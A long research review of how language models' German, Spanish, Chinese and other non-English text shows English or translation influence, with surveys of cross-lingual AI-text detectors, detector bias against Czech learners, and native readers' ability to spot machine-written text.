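The prompts may have raised the German and Spanish figures. The opening sentences seem to come from speeches first given in English, so a model writing German would have had to continue a machine-translated sentence in the same style. But this would have affected the Greek texts in the same way, and they scored lower, so the prompts can hardly be the main cause.

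Valentini and colleagues repeated the test on Europarl-UdS, a cleaner version of the corpus that includes only speeches confirmed to be by native speakers. The new classifiers were less accurate, at 96.7% for German and 88.5% for Spanish, perhaps partly because they had less than half as much training text. The German classifier recognised only 76.0% of Gemini's translations and 60.6% of Llama's. It still labelled 18 to 26 percentage points more of the models' German as translated than the English classifier did of their English, which showed almost no traces of translation. The pattern was similar in Spanish. Europarl's mixed group of speakers therefore doesn't fully explain the gap between English and the other two languages, though the size of the gap depends on the corpus.

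### Ordinary words and a small test with readers

The most useful word for the German classifier was *auch* ("also"). Native speakers use it more often than translators do, possibly because English speakers leave out "also" in many places where Germans would say *auch*, so the translator has nothing to translate. *Auch* has a weight of −0.327, so a higher frequency moves a text towards "original". The formal adverb *äußerst* ("extremely") has a weight of +0.200 and moves a text towards "translated".

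The models mostly avoided *äußerst*, but their use of *auch* was closer to translators'. Valentini and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings removes words that strike people as odd but doesn't correct a common word being slightly too rare, because nobody notices. This would also explain why readers and the classifier disagreed.

The researchers showed a native speaker of each language 60 single sentences, drawn from every kind of text in the experiment, and asked which ones were translated. The German annotator flagged none of Gemini's sentences and 37.5% of Llama's. The Spanish annotator flagged 28.6% for both models. The annotators mostly cited unusual words or word combinations.

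This test is far smaller than other studies of native readers, and the annotators were members of the research team. Each percentage probably rests on only a few sentences, since 37.5% fits three out of eight and 28.6% fits two out of seven. If the annotator normally flagged a quarter of Gemini's sentences, the chance of no flags in eight would be about 10% (0.75⁸). The classifier also had whole passages, and a reader can't tell from one sentence that *auch* is too rare.

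A text can also score low because its language is unnatural. In Spanish, the article *el* raises the score, and Llama used it less than half as often as Gemini or the human writers did. Valentini and colleagues report that the classifier flagged fewer texts when Llama wrote in English and Google Translate translated the result into Spanish than when Llama wrote directly in Spanish. They think the missing articles may be the reason. Llama's Spanish score therefore partly reflects its infrequent use of *el*, which makes its Spanish less natural but which the classifier associates with native writing.

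### Greek and Pashto

The models' Greek and Pashto looked less translated than their German and Spanish. Valentini and colleagues suggest this is partly because the models saw less translated text in Greek and Pashto during training, since texts paired with English translations are more common for German and Spanish. But Kunz and colleagues point out that translations make up a large part of web text, especially in low-resource languages. Both may be right, since a language can have less translated text in total but a larger share of it. Still, a model that learns Pashto from web text full of translations would probably pick up traces of translation. Valentini and colleagues also mention that Greek and Pashto have very flexible word order, and that English patterns may be harder for a model to suppress in German and Spanish because these languages are so close to English.

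The Greek result is reasonably solid because the classifier was nearly perfect on human Greek. The Pashto result is much weaker. The classifier got one in eight human texts wrong and was tested on only 100 texts of each kind. As Valentini and colleagues note, their native texts from the Pashto Wikipedia may include translations, so the classifier may have learned to accept some translated Pashto as original.

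The makeup of the Pashto corpus could also have lowered the score. The native texts are the first ten sentences of Wikipedia articles, and the models also had to write the first ten sentences of an article. The human translations are of ten-sentence passages from English Wikipedia articles, not necessarily the openings. A model's text could therefore resemble the native texts just because both introduce a topic. The classifier also does not check for mistakes, so Pashto with wrong endings could still pass as original.

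### A graded measure of translationese

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translationese-index*, argue that translationese is a matter of degree, and that a classifier sorting originals from translations can be misled by other differences, such as topic. They compare different translations of the same text instead. A large model translated English passages into Chinese twice, once literally and once idiomatically. Liu and colleagues then trained one small model on the literal versions and another on the idiomatic ones. The index of a new translation is the difference between the two models' estimates of how likely it is:

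- **Index** = log P(text, by the literal model) − log P(text, by the idiomatic model)
- Invented example: if the literal model gives a translation a probability of 0.004 and the idiomatic model 0.001, the index is log 4 ≈ 1.4.
- If the two probabilities were the other way round, it would be about −1.4.

Genre and author should affect both models in the same way and so cancel out, and they largely did. With the small models trained on 1,000 pairs from *Oliver Twist*, the index separated literal from idiomatic versions of other passages from the novel in 95.8% of cases, and of modern blogs, news and magazines in 95.2%. It was 79.0% accurate on English–German and 82.3% on English–French, although the models had been trained only on Chinese translations. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues chose the best threshold for each test set afterwards.

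The index correlated with expert ratings at 0.418 on translations that had not been deliberately made literal or idiomatic, so it accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in those ratings (0.418² ≈ 0.17). It mainly measures literalness, because that is how the two training sets differ.

Researchers cannot apply the index directly to Valentini and colleagues' question either, because it also uses the source text, and a chatbot that writes a German letter from scratch doesn't have one. They could train the two small models on the translations alone, but they would have to check whether the index still matched readers' judgments.

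### An English "accent"

Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, measured the distance between machine and human text without using translations. Six open models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families wrote descriptions of 3,722 topics in English, French and Chinese. The researchers compared the word frequencies in these descriptions with those in Wikipedia's articles on the same topics, using a distance measure that is zero when the frequencies are identical. As a baseline, they measured the distance between separate samples of the Wikipedia articles.

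| Distance in vocabulary (%) | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 23.1 | 24.3 | 25.9 |
| Closest model to human | 23.3 | 28.7 | 33.3 |
| Average of the six models | 26.6 | 32.2 | 37.0 |
| Furthest model from human | 30.4 | 38.4 | 41.0 |

In English, the best model was almost as close to the human texts as they were to each other. The average model was about 4 points further away than the baseline in English, 8 in French and 11 in Chinese. This fits the idea that models write less naturally in languages less similar to English, but three languages are too few to establish it, and a larger distance could have causes other than the influence of English.

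Guo and colleagues looked for sequences of word classes that are common in English and in Chinese text generated by Llama 3.1 8B but rare in native Chinese. The table shows how often these sequences occur per 40,000 sequences.

| Pattern | English example | Native English | Llama's Chinese | Native Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective, conjunction, adjective | *blue and white* | 37 | 22 | 4 |
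| Pronoun, auxiliary, verb | *he was named* | 175 | 56 | 10 |
| Preposition, determiner, noun, preposition | *at the end of* | 300 | 22 | 3 |

Chinese writers often put adjectives side by side without "and", and they use the passive less than English writers. Llama's Chinese fell between native Chinese and human English on all three patterns counted. The researchers conclude from a two-dimensional plot that its sentence structures are closer to human English than to native Chinese. The counts support this less clearly, because on two of the three patterns Llama's figure is much nearer to the native Chinese one. The researchers chose these patterns because they show English influence, so the table illustrates that influence but does not measure how strong it is overall.

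All the models wrote more natural Chinese when prompted in Chinese than in English, while the results for French varied from model to model. Guo and colleagues also tried to have people rate naturalness, but the annotators found it hard to judge from individual texts, much as Valentini and colleagues' German annotator noticed nothing in Gemini's sentences.

Kunz and colleagues measured models' preferences rather than their output. They translated 600 English subtitle sentences into Swedish with an older translation program and asked native speakers to suggest more idiomatic versions. For "Let's go", the literal version is *Låt oss gå* and the idiomatic one is *Nu går vi*, "now we're going". They then tested which version smaller Swedish and multilingual models assigned a higher probability. The models often favored the literal version, even when the prompt left out the English sentence, though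 they did so less often in that case. This suggests that these models have some preference for translated Swedish even when they aren't translating.

### Does the model work in English internally?

One explanation for translationese is that a model does much of its processing in something close to English, then turns the result into German or Chinese. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English.

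A language model processes text in a series of layers, and only the last is meant to predict the next word. The model's final step converts that layer's output into words. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers apply the same step to an earlier layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 the French word *fleur* to translate into Chinese. The last layer gave the correct Chinese word, but the layers before it gave the English word "flower", which did not appear in the prompt.

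In the largest version, with 80 layers, they found three phases:

- **Layers 1 to 40**: no language dominates, and the lens shows nothing usable.
- **Layers 41 to 70**: the English word is the most likely.
- **Layers 71 to 80**: the Chinese word takes over.

Wendler and colleagues think Llama works with abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, because most of the information in the middle layers has no direct connection to any word. They do not conclude that the model translates from English. The tasks were also very simple, with a single word as the answer.

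Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended the test to whole sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. For each word a model generated, they checked whether the English equivalent had appeared in earlier layers. In Mandarin, it had appeared for 71% of the words from Gemma 2 27B, 69% from Mixtral 8x22B, 55% from Llama 3.1 70B and 41% from Aya 23 35B. Aya is the most multilingual of the four models.

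They also tried to change what the models wrote about by computing the difference between a model's internal states for one topic and for others, then adding it while the model was writing. This worked better when they computed the difference from English sentences than from sentences in the language the model was writing in. Because this method changes the output, it is stronger evidence than the lens alone that the English-like states affect what the model writes.

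However, most of the words that passed through English were nouns and verbs. Function words rarely did in Llama and Aya, and Valentini and colleagues' classifier relied heavily on them, above all on *auch*. English could still influence function words indirectly. If a model plans a sentence around English nouns and verbs, it may leave out an *auch* that a German writer would have included, but nobody has shown this.

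*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) did find English function words in a test that takes a model from English to Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. Their total probability rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. Because the test involved English, it is weak evidence about what happens when a Norwegian writes to a chatbot in Norwegian.

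How much English a test finds also depends on the method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied several methods to the same internal states of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The logit lens found much more English than a method that compares each state with the states the model typically has when reading each language. English was a strong competitor in Llama 2, weaker in Aya and weaker still in Apertus, a Swiss model trained on many languages. Bayazit and colleagues can't tell which method is right, because there is no independent record of what language a model is "in". The logit lens may find English simply because English words are the easiest to read out of an intermediate state.

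*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) examines whether translating and writing use the same parts of a model. It reports that the components that matter most for correct translation also matter for grammatical text in a single language. This would be expected if writing were a kind of internal translation, but also if a model used its general knowledge of German for both tasks.

### Translated text in the training data

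The second explanation is simpler. If much of the German in a model's training text is translated from English, the model may write like a translation because it learned German from translations, even if it does nothing in English internally.

*Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found translationese, or unnaturally literal wording, in the data that developers use to train models to translate. Expert translators examined 500 training examples and marked the unnaturally literal passages, which made up more than a fifth of the text in 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones. Polishing the reference translations before training led two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to produce more natural translations. The share of GPT-4's translations with substantial translationese fell from 43% to 25% when the model revised them, but asking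 for a natural style in the first place didn't reliably help. This suggests that GPT-4 could produce more natural wording but did not use it when first translating. The study covers only translation, so its findings may not apply when a model writes something original, such as a letter.

In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) tested whether traces of translation survive training. For each of 24 languages, Kunz trained a small English model on web text that a larger model had translated from that language. None of them predicted native English as well as a model trained on native English. With a gigabyte of training text, the model trained on native English identified the grammatical sentence in about 75% of test pairs, compared with 74% for the model trained on translations from Swedish and 69% for the one trained on translations from Javanese. Models did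 better the closer the source language's grammar was to that of English.

Kunz also found that a model trained on translations from one language was better at predicting translations from languages with similar grammar. The correlation between similarity and prediction error is modest (about −0.25), but it shows that a model can learn traces of the source language from translations. Kunz's models were tiny and trained only on translations, whereas Gemini presumably learned German from both original and translated text.

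*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct test. It tuned one base model with good Norwegian in two ways. One version was trained to imitate machine-translated answers. The other was trained on 1,000 English examples to learn the format of a conversation, then on its own Norwegian answers, which another model graded; its training included no translated answers. Five native speakers compared the two for fluency and preferred the second version in 67.5% of the pairs.

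Both versions have the same base model, so any English processing inherited from it can't easily explain the difference. The training methods also differed, but Samuel and colleagues report that, in further experiments, even a few translated answers harmed fluency. The speakers judged fluency in general, so the result doesn't show that the less fluent version had more traces of English.

Bayazit and colleagues expected instruction tuning to move the models' internal states towards English, because tuning data is less multilingual than the original training text, but they found little systematic change. If tuning on translated answers makes a model's Norwegian or German worse, it may do so without this shift towards English.

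### An experiment that could separate them

The evidence is currently stronger for translated training text as a cause, because researchers have changed the data and seen the output change. Work on internal English has mainly shown that English-like states exist inside models and affect the topic of a text. The two explanations don't exclude each other, and no one has measured how much each contributes to text a model writes directly in another language.

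Valentini and colleagues propose studying models whose training data is documented. That would help, but existing models differ in many ways at once. A cleaner experiment would be to train four models of the same size on the same amount of German, changing only the origin of the German and the amount of English that comes with it:

| German training text | Little English | Much English |
|---|---|---|
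| Written by Germans | Baseline | More translationese only if internal English matters |
| Partly translated from English | More translationese only if translated text matters | More translationese under either explanation |

The researchers would then have each model write German and run the output through a classifier trained on human originals and human translations, as Valentini and colleagues did. They should also use the logit lens and at least one other method to check that the models trained on more English have more English in their middle layers. Four models the size of Kunz's would take little compute to train, but models that small may not process German through English at all, so the experiment would probably need larger ones.

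The hardest part would be finding enough German text that is certainly not translated. There are far too few speeches by confirmed native speakers to train a model. A classifier could filter translations out of web text, but a different classifier would have to measure the result, or the experiment would partly test the filter.

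## Detectors trained in one language and tested in others

Valentini and colleagues trained a classifier on human translations to look for English influence in a model's German. Detectors can also help show whether a model leaves the same traces in every language it writes. If a detector trained only on English also recognises machine-written Slovak, some of the traces it relies on must occur in both languages. If it fails, the traces may differ, or the detector may just process Slovak poorly.

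Most of the detectors in these tests are multilingual models, such as XLM-RoBERTa, that researchers trained further on texts labelled as human or machine. These models represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways across languages, so training on English examples can help them detect machine text in other languages. Statistical detectors, which need few or no labelled examples, instead measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because machine text tends to be more predictable than human text.

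### F1 and AUROC

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that are machine-written and the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for machine texts and for human texts. AUROC, which Kirichenko and the Korean detector studies also used, is the probability that a detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one.

Macro F1 is harder to inflate than accuracy when one class is much larger than the other. Macko, Moro and colleagues (2023), in *MULTITuDE*, tested three statistical detectors that labelled every text as machine-written, in a test set where 89% of the texts were:

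- **Accuracy**: 89%
- **F1 for machine texts**: 2 × 0.89 × 1 ÷ (0.89 + 1) = 0.94
- **F1 for human texts**: 0
- **Macro F1**: (0.94 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.47

Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on a cut-off. If both human and machine texts score higher in Slovak than in English, a cut-off chosen on English will flag far too many Slovak texts as machine-written. F1 then falls sharply while AUROC stays the same, so a detector with a high AUROC in a new language may still be unusable there with the old cut-off.

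### The multilingual collections

*M4* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2023) covers seven languages, but each language other than English comes from a single source, such as Wikipedia for Arabic, question-and-answer data for Chinese and news for Urdu. *MULTITuDE* uses news articles in all 11 of its languages, and eight models wrote the AI versions from the headlines. *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) covers social media in 22 languages, and each model paraphrased human posts in three rounds. *CEAID* (Macko and Kopal, 2025) draws on later versions of *MULTITuDE* and *MultiSocial* to build a balanced test for seven Central European languages. The largest and newest collection is *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

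| Collection | Languages | Human texts | Models | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 7 | Different sources for each language | 6 in English, 1 or 2 elsewhere | 148,000 |
| MULTITuDE | 11 | News | 8, including GPT-4 and LLaMA 65B | 74,000 |
| MultiSocial | 22 | Posts from 5 platforms | 7, including GPT-3.5 and Gemini | 472,000 |
| CEAID | 7 | News and social media | 8, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 | 188,000 |
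| DetectRL-X | 8 | 6 kinds, from novels to academic writing | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max | 3.5 million |

The number of languages in a dataset can be a misleading guide to how well it covers each one. MultiSocial has 11,730 test texts in English but 219 in Scottish Gaelic, and its Chinese training texts all come from Telegram.

### Transfer by language family and script

In MULTITuDE, Macko, Moro and colleagues trained detectors on English, Spanish, Russian or all three, and tested them on every language. The table gives macro F1, averaged over several multilingual detectors and all eight models. Each test had equal numbers of human and machine texts, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

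| Tested on | Family, script | Trained on English | Trained on Spanish | Trained on Russian | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Germanic, Latin | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| German | Germanic, Latin | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Dutch | Germanic, Latin | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | Romance, Latin | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Portuguese | Romance, Latin | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
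| Catalan | Romance, Latin | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Russian | Slavic, Cyrillic | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | Slavic, Cyrillic | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Czech | Slavic, Latin | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Arabic | Semitic, Arabic | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chinese | Sino-Tibetan, Chinese | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Detectors transfer well between closely related languages such as Russian and Ukrainian. The script seems to matter too. Detectors trained on Russian did no better than those trained on Spanish when tested on Czech, which is related to Russian but uses the Latin alphabet. The Russian-trained detectors scored 0.85 on Arabic, which is unrelated to Russian but also has a non-Latin script, though their lead over the Spanish-trained detectors was not statistically significant.

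English was the worst language to train on. Detectors trained on Spanish did better even on German and Dutch, which are more closely related to English, and tripling the English training data raised the score on Arabic only from 0.54 to 0.56. Macko and colleagues suspect that English gives different results because it dominates the training text of both the writing models and the detectors. Another possibility is that the models of 2023 wrote worse Spanish than English. A detector trained on Spanish may then have learned to spot clumsy wording and mistakes, which also occur in machine-written German and Arabic, while a detector trained on English had few examples to learn from. If so, part of Spanish's advantage should shrink as models improve.

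The same experiments suggest that some of these traces come from tuning. When detectors were trained on one model's texts and tested on another's, the models fell into two groups, with OpenAI's models in one and LLaMA 65B and Meta's OPT models in the other. Alpaca and Vicuna were built from LLaMA but tuned on text from OpenAI's models, and they fell into the OpenAI group. Macko and colleagues point to similar architectures within each group, but the tuning text better explains why Alpaca and Vicuna belong with OpenAI's models. This agrees with the finding in English that much of the recognisable style comes from tuning.

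Among Central European languages, how closely the training language was related to the test language predicted little about how well a detector worked. Macko and Kopal trained detectors on Czech, German, Croatian, Hungarian and Polish, singly and in every combination, and tested them on Slovak and Slovenian. German worked as well for Slovak as Czech did, with an AUROC of 0.96 each. For Slovenian, Polish and Czech came first at about 0.94, and Croatian, its closest relative of the five, came last at 0.86. Training on two languages generally worked better than training on one, but all the averages lay between 0.93 and 0.97. The same models generated the text in every language, so the study did not test detectors on a new language and a new model at once.

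MultiSocial's statistical detectors, which used an English-centred model and no training examples, did better in some small languages than in English. One reached 0.94 in Hungarian and 0.93 in Czech, compared with 0.80 in English and 0.68 in Catalan. These differences may partly reflect the mix of platforms, which varies by language, since the detectors averaged 0.88 on Discord posts and 0.69 on Gab posts. An older detector that OpenAI had built for English scored 0.13 in Hungarian, meaning it rated the human post as more machine-like in 87% of pairs of human and AI posts.

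The newest results come from DetectRL-X, which uses models from 2024 and 2025. Wu and colleagues report that their most stable detector, built on the multilingual model mDeBERTa, had an F1 of 99.96% on languages in its training data and 97.6% on new ones. The scores of statistical detectors fell far more, especially between Indo-European languages and Arabic or Chinese. The losses are smaller than in MULTITuDE, possibly because there was much more training text.

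However, Wu and colleagues added a third class, human texts that Qwen-Max had polished, expanded or condensed. The same detector then scored 96.8% on languages it was trained on and only 76.3% on new ones. The differences between edited and original text seem to depend more on the language than the differences between purely human and purely machine text.

### Which model wrote it

In attribution, a classifier has to name the model that wrote a text, not just detect that it was AI-generated. *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, used news in 18 languages from a later version of MULTITuDE. The eight possible authors were a human and seven models: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 13B, Aya-101, OPT-IML 30B and Eagle 7B. Guessing would give a macro F1 of 0.125.

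With training examples in all 18 languages, the two best classifiers reached 0.93. The models' text therefore has recognisable patterns in every language tested, including Slovak (0.97) and Greek (0.93). Scores were much lower when the classifiers were tested in languages they had not been trained on. The table shows the best score for each family, and the last column used a third as much text from each of the three languages.

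| Tested on | Trained on English | Trained on Spanish | Trained on Russian | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic (3 languages) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Romance (3) | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Slavic, Latin script (5) | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Slavic, Cyrillic script (3) | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Hungarian | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Greek | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
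| Arabic | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Chinese | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The family averages include the training language, so the 0.60 for English and the Germanic languages overstates how well detection transfers. Across all 18 languages, the best classifier trained on English scored 0.43, compared with 0.56 for the best trained on Spanish and 0.68 for the best trained on Russian.

La Cava and colleagues suggest that Russian, with its many word endings, pushes a classifier to learn deeper signals than English does. Their further tests make this doubtful, because training on Bulgarian, whose nouns have lost almost all their case endings, gave the same overall score as training on Russian. Eight of the 18 test languages are Slavic, which favours any Slavic training language in the average, but this doesn't explain why Russian was also the best training language for Hungarian, Greek,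 Arabic and Chinese.

English texts were among the hardest to attribute, even with training examples in every language. La Cava and colleagues think this is because the models write more alike in English, their strongest language. Perhaps each model also makes its own mistakes in its weaker languages, which would make it easier to recognise in Slovak than in English.

Changing the genre lowered scores more than changing the language did. When La Cava and colleagues ran their classifiers on MultiSocial's posts, the best one scored 0.24, down from 0.90 on news. The task had also changed, since the language models had paraphrased posts instead of writing from headlines. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study doesn't show whether the models of 2026 are still as easy to tell apart.

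### Formatting, topic and source

When a detector trained in one language works in another, this is good evidence that AI text has a shared style only if the datasets have nothing else in common, and researchers usually prepare the data for every language in the same way. All the human articles in MULTITuDE come from one scraped collection, so leftovers from text extraction, which misled Kirichenko's Russian classifier, could help a detector in every language. Macko and colleagues write that they did not analyse the machine articles in detail, so these may contain telltale traces too.

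Prompts can cause the same problem. Devalla, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *IndicDetect*, collected texts in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil from GPT-4.1, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. With a fixed prompt, nearly all the machine-written academic texts in Telugu opened with almost the same sentence, so a detector could have learned to recognize that sentence without learning anything about Telugu style. They therefore had the models write from four keywords taken from each human text, which also brings the topics of the human and machine texts closer together.

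In M4, differences in source can make transfer between languages look worse than it is. Training a detector on its Russian texts and testing it on its Urdu news changes both the language and the source, so either could cause a low score. A stronger test would train a detector on English news from one source and test it on Slovak news from another, written to different prompts, after removing the formatting from both.

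### Non-native writers of Czech

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays written by Chinese students for the TOEFL English exam and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American essays as AI-generated. Liang and colleagues attributed the difference to the smaller vocabulary people use in a second language, which makes their text more predictable to a language model and so makes it look machine-written.

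Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated the comparison in Czech. They had a small base model, Llama 3.2 1B, estimate how likely each token was, given the tokens before it, and averaged the results:

- **Surprise** = −(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₙ) ÷ n
- Invented example: three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 give (0.69 + 2.30 + 3.91) ÷ 3 = 2.3.

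They call this entropy, but it differs from the entropy of a text's own vocabulary. The table shows the average surprise and the share of essays that three detectors wrongly flagged: a simple classifier based on word frequencies, one built on the Czech model RobeCzech, and the commercial detector Plagramme.

| Writers | Surprise | Word frequencies | RobeCzech | Plagramme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech: learners, two or more years of study (450 essays) | 3.48 | 8.7% | 47.6% | 2.0% |
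| Czech: native schoolchildren (450) | 3.19 | 6.2% | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| Czech: proficient learners (29) | 2.97 | 24.1% | 89.7% | 0.0% |
| Czech: native speakers aged 16–18 (29) | 2.85 | 24.1% | 62.1% | 3.5% |
| English: TOEFL essays (91) | 2.50 | – | – | 23.1% |
| English: American eighth-graders (88) | 2.99 | – | – | 0.0% |

The learners' Czech was less predictable than the native children's, the reverse of the English result. Al Ali and colleagues explain this by two opposite effects. A small vocabulary makes a text more predictable, while misspelt words and wrong endings make it less so. Czech has many endings to get wrong, so the second effect is stronger. That is plausible, but the contrast could also come partly from the learners' level. Many of the Czech learners still made frequent mistakes, while the TOEFL candidates may have been more advanced. Among proficient learners of Czech,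 the gap was small and not statistically significant.

Much of RobeCzech's apparent bias against learners came from non-breaking spaces in the native children's essays. No other collection in the study contained these characters, and the detector treated them as a sign of human writing. When Al Ali and colleagues replaced them with ordinary spaces, the share of native essays that it wrongly flagged rose from 28.4% to 57.6%, which was higher than the share for learners.

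None of the three detectors was consistently biased against learners, so the claim that detectors are biased against non-native writers does not hold for languages in general. For English, the claim holds in a weaker form. Plagramme wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, which is better than the 2023 average but still a large gap. Its verdicts were almost unrelated to how predictable the essays were, so the explanation from 2023 doesn't fit this detector. The Czech tests can't rule out a small bias, because Plagramme was tested on at most 100 essays from each group, and the 2% and 1% it flagged amount to two essays and one.

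In Czech, the kind of text affected the detectors' results more than the writer's first language did. The word-frequency classifier flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as machine-written. RobeCzech flagged 66% of them and Plagramme 4%.

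## Readers' judgments in their own language

A detector may recognise machine-written Czech by differences that no Czech reader would notice. To find out what readers do notice, researchers show native speakers human and machine texts and ask which is which, and sometimes which they like better. The results vary widely with the readers, the kind of text and its length.

### Expert readers in nine languages

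Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, ran the widest test, with 16 datasets in nine languages. To measure how well people can do at best, they chose 19 annotators who work on language technology and knew what chatbot text looks like: six final-year undergraduates, three master's students, six doctoral students and four postdocs. Nearly all of them judged texts in their native language. The machine texts came from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often alongside a model aimed at the language, such as AceGPT for Arabic. Usually an annotator saw a human text and a machine text side by side and picked the human one, so guessing would be right half the time.

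| Language | Texts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | News (two sources) | 93% and 100% |
| Arabic | Summaries of articles | 82% |
| Arabic | Dialect tweets, shown singly | 50% |
| Chinese | Online answers, school essays, government reports | 97–100% |
| English | Summaries of peer reviews | 99.8% |
| Hindi | News | 85% |
| Italian | Local crime news | 88–100% |
| Japanese | News | 86% or 62% |
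| Kazakh | Wikipedia passages | 80% |
| Russian | News | 100% |
| Russian | Summaries of academic articles, shown singly | 80% |
| Vietnamese | News summaries | 80% |
| Vietnamese | Wikipedia introductions | 51% |

Average accuracy was 87.6%, while many earlier studies, mostly of English text by GPT-3.5, had found people close to guessing. The scores in the table can't be used to rank the languages, because the kinds of text differ and one person made all the judgments in 16 of the 21 tests. The kind of text mattered a lot in Vietnamese, where the annotator did no better than guessing on Wikipedia introductions, perhaps because GPT-4o had learned their style from Wikipedia. The Arabic tweets were even harder than the 50% score suggests, because a machine had written two-thirds of them and someone who always answered "machine" would have scored 67%.

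Wang and colleagues give two figures for Japanese, 86.4% in their main table and 62% in their detailed description. Their overall average fits the 62% figure, since the 21 results average 87.6% with 62% for Japanese and 88.8% with 86.4%.

### What gave the machine away

The annotators also described the signs they had relied on, the most general of which was a lack of detail. Human news articles had exact dates, sums of money, sources and the names of ordinary people, while the models made general statements. Asked for a Wikipedia introduction to the Vietnamese city of Hai Phong, GPT-4o praised its modern infrastructure and open investment policies.

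The models also left out much that is particular to a region or religion. Hindi journalists used idioms and mixed in Urdu words, which GPT-4o avoided. The people who summarised Arabic articles used religious language with ease, while GPT-4o kept to neutral standard Arabic. The Kazakh Wikipedia passages referred to Kazakh culture more often than the machine versions did.

Machine texts varied little in structure and mood. In Chinese school essays, the models followed a "first", "then", "finally" structure and kept a neutral or positive tone, while pupils also wrote about anger, sadness and confusion. GPT-4o's Kazakh sentences often ended in *bolyp tabylady*, a formal way of saying "is".

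Some of the easiest signs of AI-generated text to spot have little to do with the language. The larger models put the headlines of their Italian articles between double asterisks, the Markdown code for bold type, and the annotator needed only two or three examples to recognise them. In one set of Arabic news, the main clue was that the human articles were single blocks of text while GPT-4o's had paragraphs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the missing paragraph breaks may come from the conversion of the human texts, not from the journalists.

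Stray words from other languages were mainly a sign of weaker models. Arabic tweets by Qwen2, a 2024 model, contained foreign words and mixed dialects, and some machine-written Japanese contained Chinese or Korean. But a foreign word doesn't always mean that a machine wrote the text. In the other set of Arabic news, the journalists occasionally used English terms, while GPT-4o wrote entirely in Arabic.

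### Polite endings in Japanese news

Japanese writers choose between a polite style of sentence ending (*desu/masu*) and a plain one (*da/dearu*). "The government announced a plan" ends in *happyō shimashita* in the polite style and *happyō shita* in the plain style. The polite style suits a letter or a reply to a customer, while newspapers use the plain one.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 300 articles from BBC News Japanese headlines, using four prompts for 75 articles each. One prompt asked only for an article matching the headline. The others added a request for varied expressions, a request for interviews or real events, or three sample articles. None specified a style, and GPT-4o often used the polite style. A Japanese reader will see at once that no newspaper would print such an article, even if every sentence is correct. GPT-4o may have carried over the tone it uses to answer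 users, but nobody tested this.

The annotators then wrote a new prompt that told GPT-4o to use the plain form and not to begin by rewording the headline, another of its habits. Asking for the plain form is the obvious fix, since the model only has to switch between two familiar styles. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the new articles followed the instruction, and the readers' accuracy barely changed, from 86.4% to 86%. (If the correct starting figure is 62%, the new articles were easier to spot.) The readers must have had other clues, such as the garbled sentence "This four has shocked the entire UK" in one of the original articles.

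Separating a model's default from its ability takes at least a short, ordinary request and a prompt that names the conventions. A researcher who used only ordinary requests might conclude that GPT-4o doesn't know how Japanese newspapers are written. Naming the conventions every time would hide that people who simply ask for an article often get the wrong style, which a learner of Japanese might not notice. Faults that remain when the prompt names the conventions are better evidence of what the model can't do.

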